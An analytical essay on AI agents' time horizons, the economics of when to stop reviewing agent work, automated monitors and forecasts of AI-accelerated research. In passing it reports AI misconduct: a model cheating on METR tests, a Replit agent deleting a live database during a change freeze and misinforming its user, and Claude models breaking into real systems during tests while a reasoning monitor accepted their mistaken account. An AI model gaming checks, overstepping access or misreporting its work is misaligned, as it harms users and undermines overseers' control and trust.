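How the two sides measure human time may be a bigger problem than any of these objections. METR timed skilled professionals who were new to each task. Witkin points out that in a comparison METR ran on problems from its own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than such newcomers. METR also paid the newcomers by the hour, which Witkin thinks gave them a reason to work slowly, although METR offered bonuses for speed.

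If OpenAI's estimates refer to a researcher who already knows the code, an hour at OpenAI may correspond to many hours on METR's test. Dividing the 33-fold gap by 5 to 18 reduces it to about two to seven times. This adjustment is uncertain because the comparison covered only one organization's code, and familiarity may matter less elsewhere.

Horizons of 10 or 15 minutes are also hard to estimate precisely. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks in METR's test were barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. If office work is similar, a slight improvement could move OpenAI's internal horizon from 12 minutes to 30 and cut the ratio by more than half.

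The gap is probably real. OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But a factor of 33 likely overstates the difference in ability, perhaps by a lot.

### Work that a program can't score

METR's November 2026 report included a few tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI tests that METR's researchers might use in their own work. The researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On checkable tasks, by contrast, the best models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

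However, the models' judgment is improving. METR rated the test designs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". That is substantial progress for one year, but it can't be compared with a doubling time because nobody knows how far apart the two grades are. There were also too few judgment tasks to establish a trend.

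Progress on this kind of work may be slower, partly because of how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check each attempt in seconds. It is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where results may take months to appear and experts may disagree about them.

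OpenAI researchers described a similar weakness in interviews reported by The Rundown AI. They criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviews covered. But for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas.

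Even when a program can check the work, it may not check everything that matters. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, agents fix reported problems in real open-source software, and automatic tests decide whether each fix works. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. That estimate already accounts for maintainers sometimes rejecting human-written changes that their own projects had accepted.

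If half of the work that passes automatic tests is also unacceptable elsewhere, an agent that passes 80% of its tests produces acceptable work only 40% of the time. But the agents in the study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may write better code. METR also gave the agents no chance to revise their work, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. The result is therefore a poor guide to how useful agents are with a reviewer, but it is more relevant to how they would do without one, because nobody would send back the unacceptable work.

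A model can also pass a test by cheating. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to a July 2026 article in eWeek. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. METR was looking for cheating, but a company that relies on an automatic check and doesn't look for it could mistake the same behavior for good work.

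### Paid freelance projects

The best evidence that progress does carry over comes from the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and video animation. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent gets the client's brief and any accompanying files, and has to deliver finished work. Human judges compare this work with the freelancer's, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good.

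In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about a hundred projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

This rise is much harder to dismiss than a higher score on a coding test. Clients had paid for these projects because they needed the work, and a person judged the results. Much of the work was visual or creative, with no single right answer. Someone who believed in 2025 that AI progress was mostly confined to problems with checkable answers should have expected a far smaller rise.

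The practical effect of the rise depends on whether somebody reviews the work. Suppose a firm has 100 projects that would each take an employee ten hours. It gives them all to an agent, and the employee spends an hour checking each result and redoes the ones that aren't good enough.

| Agent's success rate | Hours checking | Hours redoing | Total | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 100 | 975 | 1,075 | 1,000 |
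| 41.3% | 100 | 587 | 687 | 1,000 |

In a little over a year, the agent has gone from wasting the employee's time to saving almost a third of it. A firm in this position would pay for the agent, which helps explain how AI companies' revenue could grow so fast while people kept checking the work. If the firm skipped the checking, about 59 of its 100 clients would get something worse than a professional would have made. Some of them might not mind, since the work could still be good enough for the price. But few firms could keep their clients that way, and the firm couldn't tell from the average score which projects had fallen short.

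The index also tests agents only after someone has decided what to make, written the brief and gathered the files. Arvind Narayanan, one of the Princeton researchers who studied agents' reliability, expects people to keep this kind of work. He thinks AI can take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify.

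Narayanan cites software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code, and they release software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers. Anthropic's figures fit this pattern so far. In August 2026, its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, meaning that it did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That share was less than 1% in February. The share at Anthropic's highest level of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still zero.

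## What has to be true before nobody checks the work?

An agent doesn't have to be perfect before a company can sensibly stop checking its work. Checking stops paying once it costs more than the errors it prevents. Suppose an agent does a task correctly with probability $p$, an error that nobody catches costs $L$, a review costs $c$, and reviewers catch a share $d$ of errors. The average cost of errors and reviews per task is then

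$$\text{unsupervised}=(1-p)L \qquad \text{supervised}=c+(1-p)(1-d)L$$

Unsupervised work is therefore cheaper when

$$p>1-\frac{c}{dL}$$

The table applies this to a $20 review that catches 80% of errors.

| Cost of an uncaught error | Success rate above which checking doesn't pay | Errors per 10,000 tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 75% | 2,500 |
| $1,000 | 97.5% | 250 |
| $10,000 | 99.75% | 25 |
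| $100,000 | 99.975% | 2.5 |

Each tenfold increase in the cost of an error adds another nine to the success rate the agent needs, for example raising it from 99% to 99.9%. If an error costs less than $25, this review costs more than it saves, however often the agent fails.

Factories face the same choice with incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains a rule from the statistician W. Edwards Deming that matches the formula if inspectors catch every defect. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid 30 cents to test each circuit, and a defective circuit cost $30 to repair later. Testing would have saved money only if more than 1% of circuits were defective. Only 0.015% were, so the company was wasting almost $18 on every television. In a department store, 99.9% of the transactions reaching one area were correct, but checking them all still saved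 money because a check cost 25 cents and a mistake cost $500.

Full autonomy has no single accuracy threshold, because the accuracy an agent needs depends on how much its errors cost. Suppose a company's agent does 1,000 office tasks and has a 99% chance of getting each one right. An error costs $100 on 990 of the tasks and $100,000 on the other ten. If a check costs $20 and catches 80% of errors, checking the 990 would cost $19,800 and prevent an average of $792 in losses, while checking the ten would cost $200 and prevent an average of $8,000. The company should let the agent do the 990 tasks unsupervised, but it needs a reviewer for the costliest tasks until the agent gets 99.975% of them right.

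The threshold also depends on who pays for the errors. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that companies will find it profitable to use unverified agents because others bear part of the harm. If a company bears only $1,000 of a $100,000 loss, the success rate at which it stops checking falls from 99.975% to 97.5%.

People inside a company may also stop checking AI agents' work well before the agents are reliable enough to justify it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who decides whether to check an AI's work and who cares less about errors than the employer does. In the model, a tiny difference in skill at spotting errors can determine whether the employee checks carefully or not at all. The model doesn't show how often this happens, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same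 incentive among programmers, for whom a quick skim becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.

### What else does the reviewer do?

The formula assumes the agent succeeds equally often with and without a reviewer, which is wrong if the reviewer also helps with the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 occasions when users interrupted Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. The agent also stopped on its own, often to offer a choice between approaches, clarify a vague request, or ask for a password or other access.

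Suppose an agent completes 98% of its supervised tasks, which is above the 97.5% threshold for $1,000 errors. If the user supplied a missing fact in ten of every hundred tasks, and half of those ten would have failed without it, the agent would complete only 93% on its own. A company that stopped checking because of the 98% figure would have more than three times as many errors as it expected. To measure the agent's success rate without help, the company has to let it work alone and check the results before they take effect.

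Showing that an agent meets a high reliability threshold also takes a lot of evidence. By the rule of three, showing 99.975% reliability takes 12,000 tasks in a row without an error. If reviewers miss one error in five, they need to review 15,000 tasks without finding an error, which costs $300,000 at $20 per review.

A company that stops checking its agent's work no longer learns how often the agent fails. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, mentions a company that appeared to reduce its defects by removing eight of its ten inspectors, until customers began returning faulty products with claims attached. Deming's inspection rule requires a stable process, so even "no inspection" means testing enough samples to know that the defect rate hasn't changed. An agent's error rate can change whenever its developer updates the model or its users give it a new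 kind of work. In the 1980s, Papadakis examined several manufacturing cases in which companies hoped to improve a process enough to end full inspection. In several of these cases, the companies still hadn't succeeded after a long time and had to keep inspecting everything indefinitely.

The reviewer also carries responsibility. Zheng and colleagues point out that companies often require approval even from employees who could do the job alone. Under their scheme for ExxonMobil, an agent shouldn't have more freedom than the company is prepared to answer for. Improving the model doesn't determine who is responsible for its mistakes, though insurance might. Catalini and colleagues expect a market in which firms guarantee agents' results, but insurers would first need good data on how often agents fail and how much the failures cost.

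### The ironies of automation

A common compromise is to let a system work alone while a person watches for trouble. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this often works badly in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave people the parts they can't automate. The people then get less practice but have to step in when something unusual goes wrong.

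One problem is that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm helps, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Operators also lose skill when they stop controlling a plant by hand, and people forget knowledge they don't use. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Catalini and colleagues have a similar worry today, because junior employees become expert reviewers by doing the routine work that agents are taking over.

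Operators also need to know what the process is doing. In manually controlled plants, some arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has no time for that. If the machine makes better decisions than people can, the person checking those decisions has "an impossible task". Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to act.

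Not all of this applies to software agents, because a reviewer can spend an afternoon on a finished report, while a pilot may have only seconds to act. The attention problem applies most to people who watch an agent act, or approve a long series of actions that are nearly all harmless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on this second kind of work. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers use the coding agent, which asked them to approve its actions. Partway through, the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

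The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was promoting an automatic alternative. But ordinary users approve 97% of these requests too. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, though, which suggests people review more carefully when they have fewer, more substantial things to check.

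Poor reviewing lowers the success rate an agent needs before checking its work stops being worthwhile. If each error costs $1,000 and a $20 review catches 80% of errors, reviews stop saving money once the agent succeeds 97.5% of the time. If the review catches only 13.6% of errors, that threshold falls to 85%. A company could correctly conclude that its reviews were a waste of money even though the agent had not improved, and it might do better to improve the reviews than to drop them.

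### How do people supervise agents now?

People who use Claude Code more tend to give it more freedom, according to Anthropic's February 2026 study. New users let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) They seem to have moved from approving each step to another form of supervision, in which they let the agent work and step in when needed.

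The agent's longest runs also grew. In October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by January 2026 that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes. The median turn took only about 45 seconds. These figures measure how long the agent ran, so they aren't comparable with METR's time horizons.

The longest runs lengthened steadily rather than jumping with each new model, so growing trust, more ambitious tasks and changes to the product probably mattered as well. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That may be true, but a cautious user isn't necessarily making a mistake. A success rate doesn't measure how much harm an error would do, and the user may understand that harm much better than Anthropic does.

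On Anthropic's service for outside developers, 73% of agents' actions appeared to have some human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for the more complex ones, where approving every step is less practical. Claude made these classifications and couldn't see whether a person reviewed the work later.

Automatic checks have since replaced much of the step-by-step approval. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skipped permission requests. In August, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans to another mode, in which an AI classifier allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. The company announced in October that it would extend this to most of its other Claude apps.

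People can still check the result. Adobe runs agents in the new mode to build and verify product pages, and its engineers then review the finished changes. Moving the check to the end saves time and gives reviewers something more substantial to look at, but it comes too late to prevent actions that take effect during the run.

### Can something else replace the reviewer?

People are unreliable too, yet companies let employees do most of their work without anyone checking each task, because dependable results come largely from how a company organizes the work. Deming estimated from experience that about 85% of production problems came from flaws in the system, such as bad designs or poor training, and 15% from particular workers or machines. Companies can likewise limit what agents can access, test their output and keep backups. A fair standard for an agent is therefore how well people do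 with such safeguards in place, which is well short of perfection.

Existing checks evolved to catch human mistakes, and agents may make different ones. Copies of an agent also share its weaknesses. If one employee in a hundred misreads a new tax rule, the company has one employee's errors to correct, but if its agent misreads the rule, every copy may make the same mistake.

Many errors are also easy to undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its agents' actions on the developer service were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if irreversible actions were spread randomly, 55% of jobs with 100 actions would include at least one, though they probably cluster in certain kinds of work.

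Someone also has to notice a reversible error in time. Fortune (2025) reported in July that a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes. The agent wrongly told its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that restoring the data wouldn't work, but Lemkin recovered it manually. Replit then separated test databases from live ones automatically and improved its tools for restoring data. These changes make such accidents rarer and less damaging without improving the model. But the data came back only because a person was there and didn't rely on the agent's answer.

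Agents can ask for help when they are unsure. Suppose an agent would get 95 of 100 tasks right, and it passes ten to a person, including four of the five it would get wrong. It then gets 89 of the other 90 right, or 98.9%, which is enough to leave those 90 unsupervised if an error costs $1,000. If it had chosen the ten at random, its success rate on the rest would still be about 95%.

Claude Code stops to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not ask at the right moments. The agents in Princeton's study were mostly poor at telling their successes from their failures. An agent that asks for help also needs someone on call to answer, as Waymo's cars do.

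An agent that asks for help can still save people a lot of checking. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested AI models on six kinds of financial document work, in 72 combinations of task, model and setup. In 57 of them, the AI produced a fully correct result at least once, which is enough for a successful demonstration. Only 32 met Ahuja's standard for real use, which required 99% accuracy, consistent results and, where relevant, genuine citations and informative confidence ratings.

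When the AI gave no confidence rating, people had to check all of its output. When it cited sources and rated its confidence, they could check only the least confident 49%, and in 17 of 20 cases this kept the remaining errors within 1%. Having the AI also check its own work reduced the share to 44%, but took almost twice as long and met the error limit in only 16 of 20 cases. Most of the documents were clean and computer-generated. On summaries of real filings, the confidence ratings were barely better than chance at separating correct statements from incorrect ones.

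The last option is to have another AI review the work. AI reviewers don't get tired and are cheap enough to check everything. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as either a person or another AI, so even an agent at their "approver" level may have no person approving its work. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did.

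Suppose an AI reviewer catches a share $a$ of errors before a person sees the work. If the person catches a share $d$ of the errors that remain, human review stops paying when

$$p>1-\frac{c}{(1-a)\,d\,L}$$

When an error costs $100,000, an AI reviewer that catches 89% of errors lowers the required success rate from 99.975% to 99.77%, which allows nine times as many mistakes. But the reviewer may catch a smaller share of an agent's own mistakes than of errors planted in a test. If half of the agent's mistakes come from misunderstandings that the reviewer shares, and it misses all of those, it catches only 44.5% of the total. The required success rate then rises to 99.955%, which removes most of the benefit.

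People and AI can also miss the same dangers. In the experiment, the automatic check allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of these, or 5%. They had refused 15% of the commands it blocked. Adding the testers' hurried reviews to the automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

In four more serious incidents, which Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet. The models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and nobody intervened during the runs, which took 10 to 34 hours of active work. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

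Anthropic later tested whether its automatic monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the worst incident because it accepted the model's mistaken argument that the systems were simulated. Other safeguards would have blocked that incident. An AI reviewer is therefore more useful if it has its own evidence and doesn't depend on the agent's account of its actions.

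The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that automatic checks are better than asking people to approve one action after another. But Willison notes that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

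## How long would the remaining work take, and could the pace change?

A company that will stop checking an agent's work only when the agent succeeds 99.9% of the time can use METR's time-horizon trend to get a rough date. If the hazard rate is constant during a task, each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires cutting that rate tenfold, which makes the 50% time horizon ten times as long. That takes 3.3 doublings, or about 12 months at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026.

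Suppose the company wants 99.9% reliability on tasks that take a person an eight-hour day. On the half-life model, the 50% horizon has to be 693 times as long as the task, or about 5,500 hours. The best agents in November had a horizon of 27 hours, so the number of doublings still needed is

$$\log_2\frac{693\times 8}{27}\approx 7.7$$

At 3.6 months each, these doublings would take about 28 months. The table shows how other assumptions change the date.

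| Assumption changed | Doublings needed | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 28 | Early 2029 |
| Start from a 2.5-hour horizon | 11.1 | 40 | Early 2030 |
| Hazard rate falls during a task | 14.0 | 50 | Early 2031 |
| Each doubling takes 7 months | 7.7 | 54 | Mid-2031 |
| All three | 17.4 | 122 | Early 2037 |

The 2.5-hour horizon is based on real research tasks at OpenAI. In October, its agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, which puts their 50% horizon between two and three hours. The estimate with a falling hazard rate uses $\kappa = 0.6$, the low end of Hamilton's fits for the best models. The seven-month doubling time is the average from 2019 to early 2025, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

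Of the three, the doubling time changes the date most, because the whole wait is proportional to it. A starting horizon that is ten times too long makes the forecast only one year too early. The timing error that ErnestScribbler considered could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but that would change the date by only about four months.

The table also assumes that horizons at high success rates grow as fast as the 50% horizon. METR expects this, because its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. But the 80% horizon fitted to OpenAI's internal figures hardly grew between March and October. If it kept growing that slowly, 99.9% reliability on day-long tasks would be at least 20 years away. Those fits are rough, but slow growth at high reliability would delay full autonomy far more than anything in the table.

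Even 99.9% reliability on tasks like METR's wouldn't amount to full autonomy, because those tasks are mostly in software. METR found similar growth in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some office task is a thousand times shorter than for software tasks but doubles just as fast, agents would reach the same reliability on that task three years later.

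### Counting the gaps one by one

Some forecasters have tried to list the work that test scores leave out. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) did this for the scenario *AI 2027* in *Timelines Forecast*, to estimate when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as a system that does all the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Under their definition, the company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

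Their method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with a guess at when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of automatically scored research engineering tasks. It then lists the remaining gaps, each with a harder milestone than the one before, and measures each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The table gives median estimates from Lifland, Jurkovic and two professional forecasters at FutureSearch.

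| Gap | Milestone | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects in small codebases, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Complexity | The same in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | The same without tests, from a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that have to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
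| Specialization | The actual projects of leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Many more agents than engineers, each far faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | Superhuman coder | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

A forecaster who looked only at time horizons would have missed 58% of the remaining work by Lifland's estimates and 83% by FutureSearch's. The professional forecasters also allowed almost three times as long as Lifland for gaps nobody had thought of. That row is the hardest to estimate, and the list is most likely to be too short there, because developers often discover a new problem only after solving the previous one.

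The list has no gap for reliability beyond 80% because Lifland and Jurkovic were forecasting when AI would greatly speed up research, not when companies could stop checking its work. But if a system fails at one in five month-long projects, somebody still has to check which ones failed. On the half-life model, going from 80% to 99.9% reliability on tasks of the same length takes another 7.8 doublings, or 28 months at the current pace.

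This method gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. A computational physicist examined the code and published a long critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025).

One target was the curve for time horizons. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40–45% probability to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together take a limited time:

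$$4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + \dots = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}$$

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, no matter how short it starts. A Reddit user cut the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

titotal also found that the simulation didn't use the curve that Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to RE-Bench scores. It used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, although Lifland said the fit had informed them. The sizes of the later gaps were guesses about a technology that didn't exist yet, so there was no good way to check them. To show how little the data settled, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's early measurements. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to ten years away, or never.

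Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty and agreed to fix several mistakes, but still said that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. By then, Lifland had revised the model, which moved the median for benchmarks and gaps from 2028 to 2030.

There are now twenty more months of data to compare with the two main curves. Starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, a steady doubling every 4.5 months gives 5.4 hours by November 2026. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches about 12 hours. The best models' 80% horizon in November was probably between 4.5 and 9 hours, so the steady doubling has been more accurate so far. This isn't a full test of the simulation, because the simulation also included a speed-up from AI research and METR's tasks have changed.

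The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now uses a different simulation called the AI Futures Model. It is meant to model how AI automates research and how this speeds up later progress. One of its main quantities is "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try next. In August 2026, even the group's most bullish forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, didn't expect an AI researcher better than any human team until about the end of 2028. The group moved that date in November, after METR published its study of Anthropic.

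### How much is AI speeding up its own development?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, computing and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

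The main public evidence that the pace has increased is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

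The acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from all developers. Either Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, or Anthropic optimizes its models less for benchmarks than other companies do. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that without unreleased models, the data could fit one jump in otherwise steady progress. The index's units may also be uneven, so "twice as fast" may not mean twice as much practical progress.

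METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust part of the conclusion without checking it. But METR took no payment from Anthropic and had far better access than anyone else outside the company. Some acceleration is very likely, though its size is much less certain.

Speeding up overall progress by a factor of two requires a much larger boost to researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better software. If the two used to contribute equally and compute still grows at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and a simple model of how the two combine is

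$$\text{software progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labor}\times\text{experiment compute}}$$

With no change in experiment compute, tripling software progress takes nine times as much labor. Cotra also allows for a smaller software speed-up, so her range is four to nine times. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that the boost to labor today may be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that it is twelvefold. Cotra thinks the boost could compound rapidly, since better models speed up the researchers who build the next ones.

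The same formula also limits how fast the loop can run. If labor doubles again but experiment compute doesn't, software progress speeds up by only 41%.

A small experiment gives more direct evidence that newer models help researchers more. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task that a computer could score, so it provides little evidence about choosing research directions. But it measured how much work people got done rather than how productive they felt.

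### The new dates for 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The term means that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that by the end of 2027, AI would be able to automate all white-collar work.

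They estimate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, on the measure where Todd's review had found the scenario furthest behind. They used several methods to turn this estimate into a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the simulation runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
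| Extend the trend in research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The five forecasts give similar dates, but they aren't independent. All of them rely on data from Anthropic, and most also rely on METR's conclusions about the company. If the 2x estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early.

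The earliest date also relies on a small set of unusual simulation runs, because it keeps only those that match a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Three months before, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave that less than a 4% chance. The simulation had badly underestimated the speed-up, which is a good reason to move the dates earlier, but it doesn't show that the remaining runs describe the next year correctly. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly because of the urgency and may have made modeling errors.

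The forecast from Anthropic's automation record uses trends in the lower capability levels to predict when AI will reach the top one. In August, the top level still accounted for none of the work, so the forecast has no data on how hard the last step is.

A superhuman AI researcher also wouldn't need to be fully autonomous. It has to outperform a human team without AI, and it could do that while making mistakes a human reviewer would catch. AI that could automate all white-collar work would be much closer to full autonomy, and Lifland and colleagues are less sure about when it would arrive.

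Forecasters should also avoid counting the speedup from AI twice. METR measured its 3.6-month doubling time while AI was already helping developers, so the 28-month wait already reflects some of that help. It would be shorter only if the pace increased further.

### Could time horizons grow faster than exponentially?

With exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, agents would reach 99.9% reliability on day-long tasks in 20 months instead of 28. Starting from a 2.5-hour horizon, they would take 25 months instead of 40.

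Lifland and Jurkovic argue that each doubling of task length may require fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can run a one-month project already knows how to plan, keep notes and recover from setbacks, and may need to learn little more for a two-month project, whereas going from one hour to two could be harder. titotal doubts this, because a beginner can get through a week-long coding job with tutorials, but a year-long one usually requires years of experience. There are also fewer examples of long projects to train models on.

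Growth in horizons could also accelerate if agents steadily got better at fixing their own mistakes. If an agent fixes a share $r$ of its mistakes, its horizon is proportional to $1/(1-r)$. Suppose developers raise that share by one percentage point a month, starting from 90%. The horizon doubles after five months, when the share is 95%, then again after two and a half months, and again after just over one. Progress would probably slow before the share reached 100%, though, because the last remaining mistakes would be ones the agent can't recognize.

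Even a superhuman agent could have a finite horizon, because METR measures how often an agent succeeds rather than whether it beats a person, and people also fail more often on longer tasks. The argument that an AI would have an infinite horizon if it did as well as people on tasks of any length assumes that the horizon is the length at which the AI falls behind people.

For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve matched the data much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. Since then, the doubling time has roughly halved. This could be the start of continuing acceleration or a single shift to a faster exponential, and the data so far would look much the same in either case.

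Some test scores have risen much more suddenly than time horizons. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, but leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Anyone who took the March score to mean that almost all the work remained would have expected this progress to take much longer.

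A score can jump suddenly without a sudden jump in ability. On a task with 100 steps, an agent that gets 95% of steps right finishes 0.6% of the time, while one that gets 99.7% right finishes 74% of the time. Going from the first to the second means cutting the error rate about 17-fold, or four doublings of the horizon, which is a lot for eight months but not unheard of at recent rates. Agents can make a great deal of progress toward a task while their scores stay near zero, so a forecaster who waits for the scores to rise will get little warning. The same arithmetic gives less reason to expect a sudden gain in the last nines of reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%, because the score is already close to 100% while the error rate still has far to fall.

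### What could slow the pace?

Faster research doesn't help much if developers have to wait for results. If a practice task takes an agent a month, its developer gets only 12 rounds of feedback a year, however many copies work in parallel. Developers can break the task into shorter pieces, but then the model doesn't practice managing the whole project. FutureSearch's forecasters seem to have taken this problem seriously, since working without ready-made feedback was the largest gap on their list.

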